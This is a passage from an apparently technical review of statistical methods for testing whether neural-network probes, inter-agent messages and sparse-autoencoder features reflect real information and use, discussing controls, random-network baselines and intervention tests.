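Two designs from 2026 adapt random labels to data in which position matters. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) studied models that write out their reasoning before answering. They copied one hidden state at a time from this reasoning into a second run, in which the model had to answer immediately. They labelled the state "recovering" if the second run gave the right answer and "failed" if it did not, and trained a linear probe to predict this label from the state. Because states from the same chain of reasoning are strongly correlated, they tested each probe only on questions absent from its training data.

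They measured success by the probability that the probe scores a random recovering state above a random failed one, where 0.5 is chance. This probability averaged 0.836 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.796 for Qwen 2.5 7B across 25 tasks. However, early states recover the answer more often than late ones, so a probe could do well by detecting how far the reasoning has advanced.

One control gives all states at the same position a single random label, as Hewitt and Liang did for words. Probes scored 0.615 and 0.599 on these labels, so the states reveal something about position, and the mean selectivity was 0.221 and 0.197. The other control, a restricted shuffle, shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. Each position keeps its true success rate, so a probe can still benefit from information about position. Probes scored 0.552 and 0.532 on the shuffled labels, and the mean selectivity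 was 0.284 and 0.263. The shuffle addresses the worry about position more directly because it measures how much the real success rates at each position could contribute to a probe's score, whereas the fixed random labels measure how well a probe can memorise positions.

A probe could also beat the within-position shuffle by learning to recognise easy questions, without detecting any difference between states from the same question. The shuffle mixes labels between questions, so it removes any tendency for some questions to have more recovering states than others. A probe trained on the real labels could use that tendency if hidden states reveal how easy their questions are.

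*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) studied small networks that track a running quantity, such as whether the number of 1s so far is odd or how many brackets are open. Its control probes were trained on each sequence of states paired with the complete series of labels from another sequence, which preserves how the labels typically change over time. Bracket depth has 11 possible values but depends strongly on position, so a predictor that knows only the position is right 24.2% of the time. Control probes averaged between 24.15% and 24.32%, while probes on the real labels reached 100%. Position therefore explains almost none of the real probes' success beyond that baseline. Although the comparison is called "selectivity", the control doesn't test memorising in Hewitt and Liang's sense, because the exchanged labels give the probe no fixed rule that would carry over to new sequences.

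### Why removing one direction is not a test of necessity

A successful probe does not show that the network needs what the probe reads. Barez and colleagues recommend following it with an intervention, and a common one removes the probe's direction w, scaled to length 1, from the state:

h′ = h − (h·w)w.

Jiang argues that the information is still there after the removal, so researchers cannot conclude, as they often do, that the network needed it if performance drops, or did not need it if performance holds up. A new probe trained on the altered states recovered the original accuracy in every case Jiang checked. In one network that tracked bracket depth, accuracy was 100% both before and after the removal.

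A state with two coordinates shows how this can happen. Suppose the network stores a binary value y twice, as (y, y), and the probe reads the first copy. Removing the direction it reads leaves (0, y). The old probe fails, but a new one can read y from the second coordinate. If later layers use the first copy, performance drops, and if they use the second, performance stays the same. Since y is still available in both cases, neither result shows whether the network needs y to perform the task.

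Jiang's alternative repeats the removal, training a new probe each time, until linear probes do no better than chance or the number of removed directions reaches a limit. Removing many directions can itself do damage, so Jiang compares the result with removing the same number of random directions. For the odd-or-even task and a task that involves tracking rearrangements of three objects, removing a single direction had reduced the networks' accuracy above chance by at most 4.9%. In nine of ten combinations of task and architecture, repeated removal reduced it by 78% to 98%, compared with at most 3.9% for random directions, so those networks did depend on the directions the probes had found.

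The bracket task is harder to interpret because the procedure removed 100 of the 128 dimensions without bringing the probes down to chance. In one network, removing 100 random directions eliminated 59% of the accuracy above chance. The contrast was clearer with only 32 directions, where removing the probes' directions eliminated 83% and removing random ones eliminated 4%. In larger pretrained models, the probes fell to chance in only 4 of 16 runs before the procedure reached its limit of 256 directions.

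Even complete removal prevents only linear probes from reading the value. In one run of the odd-or-even task, removing 23 directions lowered a new linear probe's accuracy to 51.4%, close to the 50% expected by chance, yet the network performed as well as before. The altered state contained almost no information that a linear probe could use, but it may still have encoded the value in a form that only a nonlinear predictor could read.

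## Can a message carry information that no listener uses?

A message, like a network's internal state, can carry a lot of information that a probe or a mutual information estimate detects but no listener uses.

Lowe and colleagues established this problem in 2019 by distinguishing positive signalling from positive listening. An agent shows positive signalling if its messages depend statistically on its observations or actions. It shows positive listening if some message from another agent changes its behaviour, compared with receiving a vector of zeros. Nearly every agent with a channel meets these definitions to some degree, so it is more useful to ask how strongly it meets them. Their experiments showed that positive signalling can occur without positive listening, even though an agent gains nothing from informative messages that its partner ignores.

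### Messages that predict actions and change nothing

Two agents play a game in which a payoff matrix gives each agent's reward for every combination of their actions. The program draws new payoffs from a Gaussian distribution in every round, and both agents see all of them. One agent sends a symbol, the other answers with a symbol, and then both act at the same time. The symbols have no direct effect on rewards. Each agent has 2, 4 or 8 actions, and the alphabet has 4, 6 or 10 symbols.

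Lowe and colleagues measured speaker consistency, the mutual information between an agent's message and its own next action. A normalised version comes from *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018). In the 2-by-2 games, speaker consistency was 0.202 nats out of a possible 0.693, about as much as for a symbol that matches one of two equally common actions four times in five. Symbols drawn at random gave 0.001, no more than sampling bias would produce in 1,000 test games. Plots of the trained policies also showed one agent clearly announcing its next move. These results appear to show that the agents had learned to coordinate by talking.

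To test this, the researchers trained new agents under three altered conditions. The table shows speaker consistency in nats, averaged over ten training runs, with standard errors of up to 0.09.

| Training condition | 2 × 2 games | 4 × 4 games | 8 × 8 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.202 | 0.510 | 0.541 |
| Agents receive random symbols instead of the real ones | 0.198 | 0.487 | 0.597 |
| Message output never trained | 0.171 | 0.428 | 0.686 |
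| Separate networks for messages and actions | 0.028 | 0.124 | 0.020 |

Speaker consistency hardly changed when random symbols replaced the real messages, even though those messages could no longer affect any agent. Rewards hardly changed either. In the 2-by-2 games, the average stayed between 1.39 and 1.43 in all four conditions. The same pattern appeared with a different learning algorithm and agents that remembered the last five rounds.

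The architecture causes this. In the normal agents, the same hidden layers produce both messages and actions, and only the output layers are separate. The action output is linear, so the last shared layer has to arrange its inputs so that a flat boundary separates those that require different actions. The message output is computed from this same arrangement.

Suppose the last shared layer has one important activation, which is +2 before action A and −2 before action B. The message output scores each of four symbols by multiplying this activation by that symbol's random weight. At +2 the symbol with the largest weight gets the top score, and at −2 the symbol with the smallest weight does. These are always different symbols, so the top-scoring symbol reveals the action even though the weights are untrained. In a real network, other activations and the random sampling of symbols weaken the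 effect but don't remove it.

In Lowe and colleagues' 4-by-4 games, messages and actions still shared 0.124 nats of information when separate networks produced them, compared with 0.008 for random symbols. The paper's claim that the dependence disappears is therefore a little too strong for these games. Both networks still see the same payoffs, and a message that varies with the payoffs will usually carry some information about an action that also varies with them.

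The agents ignored messages that predicted their partner's move because the payoffs, which the listener could already see, contained the same information. When the researchers trained probes to predict that move with and without the message, leaving it out barely reduced their accuracy. Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues (2019) describe another obstacle in *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*. If a speaker's symbols are close to random, the listener often does best to ignore them, and then the speaker has no reason to improve them. Training methods that reward varied behaviour push the speaker further towards randomness.

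### Why a shuffle test doesn't help

Small samples and drift do not explain the link between message and action in these games. In the 2-by-2 games, shuffled data from 1,000 rounds would exceed 0.004 nats only about one time in twenty, so a value of 0.2 nats is highly significant. The 0.028 nats from separate networks would also be significant. Shuffling within blocks of time or testing on fresh rounds would lead to the same conclusion.

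The mutual information between a sender's messages and its own actions leaves out the listener, so a control that re-pairs those messages and actions can test only the sender. To find out whether anyone uses the messages, a researcher has to change a message and see whether the receiver responds differently.

The receiver may also be the sender itself. *Self-Regulation through Communication in Evolved Neural Agents* concerns simulated agents that hear their own calls while coordinating under attack from a predator. This 2026 study found agents that called during a threat and used the call to control their own behaviour. When the researchers stopped them from hearing themselves, their fitness fell from 1.0 to 0.40. For agents that called once they were safe, it fell only to 0.90. An experiment that altered only what partners heard could miss this use. (It does not explain the result of Lowe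 and colleagues. Their agents saw their own symbols too, but the random replacements hid the real symbols from sender and receiver alike.)

### Two ways to measure listening

Instantaneous coordination, which also comes from Jaques and colleagues, is the mutual information between one agent's message and the other agent's next action. It takes the listener's behavior into account but still relies on observation alone. It is zero for the partner described earlier, even though that partner listens and always makes the best reply to a truthful announcement, because the payoffs change at random. It can be positive without any listening if a common cause, such as a picture that both agents see, determines the symbol and the action. Lowe and colleagues class the measure as sufficient evidence of listening, which is true only if no shared input or history links the agents.

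Their own proposal, the causal influence of communication, replaces the message inside each game:

1. Generate a game and fix what each agent observes.
2. Give the listener every possible message m in turn, leaving its other inputs unchanged, and read the probability of each action, p(a|m), from its output.
3. Weight each message by p(m), the probability that the speaker sends it in this game, and compute Σ p(m) p(a|m) log [p(a|m)/p(a)], where p(a) is the weighted average of p(a|m).
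4. Average the result over many games.

The payoffs stay fixed while the message changes, so the partner that always makes the best reply now gets a positive score. A shared picture can't create a spurious positive score, because the researcher chooses the message. There is also no plug-in bias within a game, since the network supplies exact action probabilities and they don't have to be estimated from counts.

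The choice of weights matters, however. If the speaker always sends the same symbol in a given situation, p(m) is 1 for that symbol and 0 for the rest, and the formula gives zero even for a listener that always follows the message. For example, if a speaker names one of eight locations without error and the listener always goes to the location named, the causal influence is zero in every game when weighted by the speaker's own probabilities, but 3 bits when all eight symbols are weighted equally. With equal weights, the formula measures how the listener would respond to any message, including those the speaker would never send in that situation.

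The measure as given also covers only the listener's next action, so it can miss effects that come many steps later. A message's influence may also be concentrated in a few moments. In the experiments of Jaques and colleagues, an agent's influence rose above its own average in fewer than 10% of time steps.

### Reading the published values

Lowe and colleagues report these averages for 1,000 test games. They also report the minimum, which they give as the value for a listener that completely ignores the message.

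| Game | Minimum | Average | Average minus minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2, 4 symbols | 1.386 | 1.408 | 0.022 |
| 4 × 4, 6 symbols | 1.792 | 1.797 | 0.005 |
| 8 × 8, 10 symbols | 2.303 | 2.303 | 0.000 |

The minima are the natural logarithms of 4, 6 and 10, the numbers of symbols. The formula above has a minimum of zero, so the published figures must contain an added constant. A message can share at most ln 2, or 0.693 nats, with a choice between two actions, so an average of 1.408 is too high to be mutual information and is not evidence of strong influence. The program would add exactly the logarithm of the number of symbols if it weighted all symbols equally and used p(a|m) instead of the joint probability p(a,m) in the numerator of the logarithm.

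Only the last column measures listening. Its value was within 2% of the minimum in 89.3% of the 2-by-2 games and 99.9% of the 8-by-8 games. The small average for the 2-by-2 games could therefore come mostly from about one game in ten, in which the message may have mattered a good deal. It is fair to say that there was almost no listening, but not that there was none.

### Messages the listener has never seen

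Replacing a message can disturb a network for reasons unrelated to the message's content. Lowe and colleagues warn against judging communication by switching off the channel after training, because networks are sensitive to unfamiliar inputs and may fail when the message becomes a row of zeros. Their formal definition of positive listening still uses zeros for comparison. They recommend training one set of agents with a channel and another without it, then comparing rewards. This avoids unfamiliar inputs but can't show which messages mattered.

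Bouchacourt and Baroni (2019), in *Miss Tools and Mr Fruit*, measured the response to unfamiliar messages directly. One of their agents saw a fruit and the other saw two tools, and they exchanged single symbols from an alphabet of ten until one of them picked a tool. Both earned a reward if it was the better tool for that fruit. For each symbol, the researchers compared the listener's next choice and reply with its average behaviour over ten randomly drawn replacement symbols. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two is the message effect. It is computed for the symbol the speaker actually sent, so it still works if the speaker is deterministic.

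A game counted as bilateral communication if at least one message in each direction had an effect above 0.1. Agents without memory from turn to turn chose the better tool 96.9% of the time with a working channel and 84.8% without one. Bilateral communication occurred in 88% of games with the channel and 1.4% without it.

Agents trained without a channel had only ever received one fixed dummy symbol, which carried no information. Replacing it still produced average effects of 0.13 on the agent with the tools and 0.05 on the agent with the fruit. These values show how much a network may react to novelty alone, and the threshold of 0.1 lies between them. The 1.4% is also artificially low, because around half of those games ended on the first turn, before messages could pass in both directions. Agents with memory held longer exchanges, and the difference was still very large, at 78% with a channel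 and 3.8% without.

The working channels had average effects of 5.0 on the agent with the tools and 3.9 on the agent with the fruit. These averages do not measure information about the listener's response. If the real symbol always made up a tenth of the replacements, the effect could not exceed ln 10, or 2.3 nats. But the random draw leaves the real symbol out about a third of the time, and the effect can then be much larger.

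Memory also let the agents communicate without symbols. The agent with the tools could continue the game when the first tool's end was round, and its partner could use the fact that the game had not stopped. Performance without symbols rose from 84.8% to 88.5%. The message effect holds the decision to continue fixed, so it excludes this influence.

### Swapping messages between examples

In 2026, researchers applied these interventions to language models that exchange internal activations instead of text. A simple way to avoid unfamiliar inputs is to give the receiver a real message that the sender produced for another example. This shuffles messages in the running system rather than in its recordings, changing which example each message is paired with while keeping the set of messages the same.

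*When Does Latent Communication Pay?* (Cheng, Das and Ramnath, 2026) tested systems in which a sender passes a receiver a key-value cache, the intermediate results a model stores while reading. In one task, only the sender saw four invented facts, and the receiver had to answer a four-choice question about them. The other task used medical exam questions from MedQA, which the receiver could try to answer alone. The table shows Qwen3-8B's accuracy.

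| Cache given to the receiver | Private facts | MedQA |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 100% | 75.2% |
| From another example | 11% | 74.8% |
| All zeros | 2% | 60.5% |
| Random numbers | – | 0% |

On MedQA, the message scored 14.7 points higher than zeros, but swapping in the cache from another example showed that hardly any of this gain depended on which question the sender had read. With the private facts, the receiver did use the wrong cache. About 64% of its answers matched the correct answer for the other example, which put its accuracy well below the 25% expected from guessing.

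Wrong messages hurt a listener that trusts its messages, so the drop in accuracy after a swap measures how much the listener uses messages, not how much they help. In *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents*, Gazzaev, Muravyov and colleagues (2026) split the evidence for science questions between two agents. The receiver was right 72.6% of the time with no message, 80.8% with the real one and 46.8% with another question's message. Accuracy with the real message was thus 34.0 points higher than with the wrong one, but only 8.2 points higher than with none. On an artificial task, the researchers also changed a single fact on the sender's side, and the receiver gave the answer that fitted the new fact in 72.9% of cases. This is stronger evidence of listening than a drop in accuracy, because it shows that the answers changed in the predicted direction.

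Opposite effects can also cancel, which can hide a listener's use of a message. In *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, Zhang and Emu (2026) found that messages lowered Qwen3-4B's accuracy on school mathematics problems by only 1.00 point. A message from a different problem lowered accuracy by 6.17 points, so accuracy was 5.17 points higher with the right message than with the wrong one. When the receiver wrote a message to itself using the same amount of computation, accuracy was 2.00 points higher than with the sender's message, a difference within the margin of error. The content of the message therefore mattered, but there is no sign that it had to come from another agent. The experiment used only 100 problems.

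A changed answer is weaker evidence than any of these comparisons. *Safe to Omit, Worth Omitting?* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) counts a question as correct if the receiver finds the right answer either alone or with a helper's message. Messages produce a large gain under this scoring, but irrelevant inputs, such as the same options in a different order or a message about another question, produced a median of 76% of that gain when matched for how many answers they changed. The gain therefore doesn't by itself show that messages contain something the receiver lacks. A receiver that reacts to irrelevant text in this way meets the definition of positive listening, although it has learned nothing from the sender.

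When messages are text, a researcher can also edit part of a message and leave the rest unchanged. *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026) reports a test that changed only the final answer line and one sentence stating the conclusion. The change significantly affected the receiver's answer in four of nine cases.

### Training agents on the measure

Eccles and colleagues turned signalling and listening into training goals. For the speaker, they rewarded messages that vary overall but depend on what the speaker has experienced, which amounts to high mutual information between the two. For the listener, they rewarded any difference between its action probabilities with the messages and without them. (A second set of outputs learned to predict the listener's usual behaviour from zeros in place of messages, so zeros were not an unfamiliar input.)

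Adding these goals made training succeed much more often. In one task, each agent saw a handwritten digit and the listener had to name the sum. With the task reward alone, the agents learned a useful code in none of 50 training runs. They learned one in 98% of runs with the signalling goal, 88% with the listening goal, and 100% with both. In the game Treasure Hunt, where one agent can see the treasure and only the other can reach it, using both goals raised the share of successful runs from 28% to 94%.

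High scores on these measures are poor evidence of communication when agents are trained directly to produce them. Eccles and colleagues note that most ways of maximising the signalling and listening goals earn little reward. For example, a speaker could report which wall it is facing, and a listener could turn left at one symbol and right at another regardless of what they stood for. Both would score well, but they would not find the treasure any sooner. Similarly, when Jaques and colleagues rewarded agents for influencing others, speaker consistency and instantaneous coordination rose, but the increase in the group's task reward is better evidence of communication. When Eccles and colleagues tried rewarding speakers for influence in the digit task, no run succeeded. They note that the most influential message for a given listener need not depend on anything the speaker has seen.

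The researchers therefore included a test of communication in Treasure Hunt whose result the training goals did not determine. In a typical successful pair, the treasure was in the rightmost tunnel about 75% of the time when the speaker sent one symbol. When the researchers overrode the channel so that the listener constantly received this symbol, the listener reached that tunnel after 36.1 steps on average, compared with 100.6 without the override. The listening goal rewarded any reaction to a symbol but did not specify that this symbol should make the listener go right.

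## How much structure do untrained networks and random codes already show?

An untrained sender's messages can already depend on its inputs. Researchers who find structure in a trained code therefore need to know how much structure the same network would show with random weights, and how much a random assignment of messages to inputs would show.

### Similar inputs, similar messages

Suppose an untrained sender describes each object with one of two symbols. Its input is a list of attributes, each marked 1 if the object has it and 0 if not. The sender computes a randomly weighted sum of the inputs for each symbol, then sends the symbol with the higher sum. If the weights are independent and Gaussian, two inputs separated by an angle θ get the same symbol with probability 1 − θ/π.

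If two objects have 11 attributes each and none in common, their vectors are at a right angle, and they get the same symbol half the time, which is chance. If they share eight attributes, the cosine of the angle is 8/11, the angle is about 43 degrees, and they get the same symbol 76% of the time. Extra layers change the figure, but a network's output usually varies smoothly with its input, so similar objects tend to get similar messages.

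Suppose there are 200 different mammals and 200 different vehicles, where any two objects of the same kind share eight of their 11 attributes and mammals share none with vehicles. In a typical untrained sender, about 86% of the mammals get the same symbol, and so do about 86% of the vehicles. In half of all such senders the two kinds favour different symbols, and the mutual information between kind and symbol is then about 0.42 bits. Shuffling the 400 pairs of kind and symbol gives more than 0.007 bits only about one time in twenty, so a shuffle test rejects independence. The test is correct that the symbol depends on the kind of object, but training didn't create that dependence.

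### Topographic similarity

Topographic similarity measures whether similar objects get similar messages, which mutual information can't detect because it treats messages as arbitrary labels. To compute topographic similarity, a researcher measures the distance between the objects in every pair and the distance between their messages, then calculates the rank correlation between the two lists of distances. The usual distance between messages is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-symbol insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one message into the other.

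Kuciński, Kołodziej and colleagues (2021), in *Catalytic Role Of Noise And Necessity Of Inductive Biases*, give an example with two colours and two shapes:

| Object | Code 1 | Code 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Red square | aa | aa |
| Red circle | ba | bb |
| Green square | ab | ab |
| Green circle | bb | ba |

The four objects form six pairs, of which four differ in one feature and two differ in both. In code 1, the first symbol gives the shape and the second gives the colour, so the number of differing symbols always equals the number of differing features, and the topographic similarity is 1. Code 2 swaps the messages for the two circles, which lowers the topographic similarity to −0.5. Red squares and green circles now have messages that differ in only one symbol, while red squares and red circles have messages that differ in both. Both codes carry 2 bits about the object, and a receiver that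 has learned either one can identify every object.

The score also depends on which features the researcher uses to measure distance. In code 2, the second symbol is "a" for red squares and green circles and "b" for the other two objects. If the researcher used shape and this odd grouping as the two features, code 2 would score 1 and code 1 would score −0.5.

### What a random code scores

There are 24 ways to assign the four messages to the four objects. Eight of them score 1 and sixteen score −0.5, so the average is zero. The average is also zero for larger sets of objects, as long as each object has its own message and the code uses every possible message. A random assignment gives every pair of objects the same expected message distance, however similar the objects are.

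Kuciński and colleagues nevertheless derive a positive average for random one-to-one codes with messages of length two, at most 0.2 for an alphabet of five symbols. The average is positive because they draw the two objects in each pair independently, so some pairs are self-pairs, which contain the same object twice. In a self-pair, the distance between the objects and the distance between their messages are both zero, which raises the correlation. With 25 objects, 4% of pairs are self-pairs, and the average is between 0.10 and 0.20, depending on how the researcher ranks tied distances. With four objects, a quarter of pairs are self-pairs. Under the usual treatment of ties, code 2 then scores 0.5 instead of −0.5, and the average random code scores 0.67. A topographic similarity of 0.2 could therefore be no better than chance or well above it, depending on whether the calculation includes self-pairs.

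Random codes also vary around their average score. With four objects, one random code in three gets a perfect score, so no shuffle test can give a p-value below 1/3. For larger sets, the shuffle has to reassign whole messages to objects. Shuffling the list of pairwise distances would treat the pairs as independent, but they share messages. With 363 objects, there are 65,703 pairs, and each message appears in 362 of them.

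### Untrained agents in a guessing game

The best-known evidence on untrained senders comes from Lazaridou, Hermann and colleagues (2018), in *Emergence of Linguistic Communication from Referential Games with Symbolic and Pixel Input*. Their speaker saw an object, such as a cat or a sofa, as a list of 573 possible attributes, of which the average object had 11. The listener used the speaker's message to pick the object out of five candidates. After training on 363 objects with messages of up to ten symbols, the listener was right 98.5% of the time. Topographic similarity was 0.26 with messages of up to ten symbols, 0.16 with up to five, and 0.13 with up to two, all significant at the 1% level.

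Lazaridou and colleagues then ran speakers and listeners with random, untrained weights. The pairs communicated no better than chance, but the speakers still gave somewhat similar messages to similar objects. The researchers suggest that well-structured inputs may be enough to produce a structured language, since neural networks tend to give similar outputs for similar inputs.

That explanation weakens the evidence that training made the language structured. The significance test compares the trained code with random codes, which untrained agents would probably beat too. Lazaridou and colleagues plot object similarity against message distance for the untrained agents but don't report a correlation to compare with the 0.26, so we can't tell how much of that value came from training. The same doubt applies to their examples of meaningful prefixes. In the trained code, 32% of mammals had messages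 beginning with the same two symbols, but an untrained speaker could also give similar animals the same prefix.

Topographic similarity is also a poor guide to whether communication works. In a version of the game with pictures, Lazaridou and colleagues' agents were right 93% of the time with a topographic similarity of 0.006. In another version, five messages sorted the objects perfectly by colour, yet the score was 0.06. Conversely, when Kuciński and colleagues scrambled their pictures in small tiles and added noise to the messages, their agents averaged a topographic similarity of 0.68 but named both features correctly only about 25% of the time. A sender that names one of two four-valued features and ignores the other would produce almost the same similarity and accuracy.

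### Two baselines for two questions

Comparing messages with a random code tests whether they are aligned with inputs at all. Some alignment can come from the architecture and the inputs without any training, so a comparison with an untrained network is needed to test whether the messages are more closely aligned than that.

Suppose a trained sender has a topographic similarity of 0.26. Shuffling its messages gives values between −0.02 and 0.02, while 100 copies of the sender with new random weights give values between 0.10 and 0.30. Similar objects do get similar messages, since 0.26 is well above the shuffled values, but there is no good reason to think that training is responsible, since 0.26 is within the range for untrained copies.

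Trained and untrained senders may also use different numbers of messages, which affects the bias of a mutual information estimate. An untrained sender that uses only 3 of its 8 symbols has a smaller plug-in bias than a trained one that uses all 8, so the trained sender could appear more informative because of bias alone. Subtracting each network's own shuffled mean before comparing the networks removes most of this difference when the dependence is weak.

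### The dead-salmon argument

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that an explanation of a network is a statistical estimate from limited data, so researchers should report its uncertainty and test it against stated alternatives. One alternative is that a network with random weights would have produced the same finding.

In its example of a randomised BERT and 300 film-review sentences, the correlations between single directions and the reviewer's opinion were an artefact of running many tests. But a probe trained on the same random activations also predicted the opinion better than chance, and the number of tests does not explain that result. The probe probably succeeded because a random network's activations still depend on which words a sentence contains, and words like "terrible" reveal the opinion.

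The proposed test works like a permutation test but uses random networks instead of shuffles. The researcher repeats the full analysis on copies of the network, each with new random weights and a newly trained probe. The p-value is calculated from the number of copies that match or exceed the trained network's score. The paper applies the test to three probing tasks, with 100 random networks each.

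Probes for opinions in film reviews did far better than guessing on every layer of the trained BERT, but no layer was significantly better than the random networks. The gap widened in the later layers, so the test may have missed a real effect. For parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the random networks, and by much less than they beat a baseline that always gives the most common tag.

The third task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using the language model Pythia-160M. The random networks kept the trained embeddings, which are the vectors that represent each token at the input. A probe on the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance in location, and this fell to about 38% after the embeddings passed through random layers. The trained layers did slightly better than the embeddings, and by the end of the network their advantage over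 random layers was about 25 standard deviations. Training the layers therefore improved the probe's predictions, but much of the location information it could read was already in the embeddings.

Randomising all the weights is the most drastic of the alternatives that the paper lists. Others keep part of the trained system:

| Alternative | What it keeps | What a higher score for the real analysis suggests |
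|---|---|---|
| All weights random | Architecture and inputs | Training contributed to the score |
| Random layers, trained embeddings | The trained vector for each token | The trained layers added something to the token vectors |
| One block of layers random | The rest of the trained network | What that block learned matters |
| Partly trained network | Everything learned up to that point | Later training contributed |
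| Randomly rotated activations | All distances and angles between states | The finding depends on individual neurons |
| Shuffled labels | The trained network and its states | The states are related to the labels |

Rotation is useful for checking claims about single neurons, but not for checking a mutual information value or an ordinary linear probe, because it changes neither the true information nor the best accuracy a linear probe can reach.

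The paper calls beating a random network a low bar, because several incompatible explanations can do so. In its smallest example, two internal nodes each copy a binary input, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. Switching off either node alone leaves the output correct. A researcher could therefore report that the network works through only the first node, or only the second, and both accounts would predict its normal behaviour perfectly. Forcing either node to 1 while the input is 0 changes the output, which shows that both nodes affect it.

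### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers hope that each dictionary entry, called a latent, stands for one concept. To check this at scale, they have a language model describe what a latent responds to, then test whether a model can use that description to recognise the tokens that activate the latent.

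In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied this procedure to Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared the trained models with several randomised versions and scored 100 latents from each autoencoder. In the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped. As a control, they gave the trained model a new random vector every time a token occurred, so no token had a consistent representation, and the scores fell almost to chance. The explanations of random networks therefore succeed because the same token always produces a similar activation.

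Heap and colleagues found that latents in random and trained networks differed in how widely their activity was spread over different tokens. In the random networks, most latents responded to one token or a few, such as "trainers" or "small". In the trained networks, the spread grew from layer to layer, and some latents responded to many different tokens that fitted a single description. An average score doesn't show this difference because a latent that responds to one word is very easy to describe.

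Heap and colleagues explain why random layers might preserve such structure. Suppose an input x is a sum of a few directions from a dictionary D, so x = Dz, where most entries of z are zero. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z. The output has the same few nonzero entries with a new dictionary, WD, so an autoencoder can still find them. In other experiments, small random networks made unstructured Gaussian inputs easier to describe with a few directions, so random layers may create some of the apparent structure themselves. Heap and colleagues do not determine which effect matters more.

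*SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, includes a follow-up on Pythia-1B. Its description scores were also only slightly higher for the trained network than for the untrained one. Tests that used human labels mostly separated the two, especially one that measured how well a few latents could predict properties such as a text's topic or language. This suggests that better measurements can distinguish trained from random networks, which is compatible with Heap and colleagues' statement that autoencoders may capture more from trained models than from random ones. Even in the follow-up, ordinary probes reached 84% accuracy on the random network's activations, against 94% on the trained network's.

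Another possible check is to retrain the autoencoder from a different random start and see whether a latent reappears. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that for a trained GPT-2, latents reappeared in about 75% of repeats on average. Latents that reappeared in nearly every repeat got higher description scores than those that almost never did, and removing them damaged the network's predictions much more. The latents that almost never reappeared mostly responded to surface features, such as punctuation or word fragments.

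Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the autoencoder instead of the language model. They fixed some of its parts at random values, or kept them close to those values, and trained the rest on real activations. These restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones, and 0.69 for predicting labelled properties, against 0.72. High scores on these measures are therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the directions the network uses. However, one restriction was fairly loose. It let each direction move until its cosine similarity with its random starting point fell to 0.8, where learning accounts for 36% of its squared length.

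### Matching a random network does not mean the information is absent

The main objection to random-network baselines is that a random network can preserve real information about its input, so comparing a trained network with a random one measures only what training added. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accepts this point about its own results. Some layers of BERT did no better than random layers at predicting parts of speech, but they still contain information about parts of speech, much of which comes from the token embeddings and survives random layers.

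Comparing a trained network with an untrained one can still be misleading if the measure is mutual information with the full internal state. A wide random layer usually gives different inputs different activations, so it may already keep all the information in the input, and training can only preserve or reduce it. A trained layer that discards irrelevant details would have less information about them than a random layer, although it might be far more useful for the task. Comparing usable information, such as a linear probe's held-out score, avoids this problem.

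The comparison is more informative for short messages, because a sender with few symbols can't transmit everything. In the example with mammals and vehicles, an untrained sender's symbol carried about 0.42 bits about the kind of object, and the rest of the variation in its messages came from irrelevant attributes. Training could raise this to the full 1 bit by making the sender use one symbol for each kind, and that rise would be good evidence that training had directed the message towards the distinction.

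The right baseline also depends on the purpose of the measurement. Shuffled data is the right baseline for checking whether a message leaks private information, since a leak matters whether or not training caused it. Lazaridou and colleagues' untrained pairs communicated at chance partly because the listener was untrained too. A listener trained on the untrained sender's 0.42-bit messages could learn to tell mammals from vehicles 86% of the time.

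## When is information in a message information about a concept?

We can't conclude what a sender's messages are about even if they depend on its inputs far more strongly than an untrained network's would and a listener relies on them. Mutual information alone can't show what they are about either, because relabelling the messages doesn't change it.

### Full information and complete misunderstanding

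If a listener always takes "fire" to mean water and "water" to mean fire, its interpretations have the maximum mutual information with the events, yet they are always wrong. Corominas-Murtra, Fortuny and Solé (2010), in *Towards a mathematical theory of meaningful communication*, use this example to argue that mutual information is "a weak indicator of communicative success". The same thing can happen with three equally common events:

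| Event | Sender's symbol | First receiver's reading | Second receiver's reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire | a | Fire | Water |
| Water | b | Water | Food |
| Food | c | Food | Fire |

The first receiver is always right and the second is always wrong, but the mutual information between event and reading is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, for both. There are six one-to-one ways to assign the symbols and six to read them. All 36 combinations give 1.58 bits, but only six make every reading correct.

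Corominas-Murtra and colleagues also let the channel swap symbols, which gives 216 combinations of sender, channel and receiver. Of these, 36 preserve the meaning, not six as they state, because for every sender and channel exactly one receiver undoes both. The share that preserves the meaning is one in six whether or not the channel swaps symbols. With eight events it would be one in 40,320.

Their remedy, consistent information, multiplies each event's contribution by the probability that the receiver reads that event correctly. It is zero for the second receiver. For two equally common events and a receiver that is right 80% of the time, it is 0.8 × 0.278 = 0.22 bits. It is zero for a receiver that guesses at random but 0.06 bits for one that is wrong 85% of the time, so it behaves oddly for bad receivers. Reporting accuracy alongside the mutual information is simpler.

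Both remedies require a correct reading of the message for comparison. In a game where the receiver has to point to a target picture, the correct reading is the one that picks out the target. But the receiver can point to the right picture without having any concept of what it shows.

### Agents that communicate about noise

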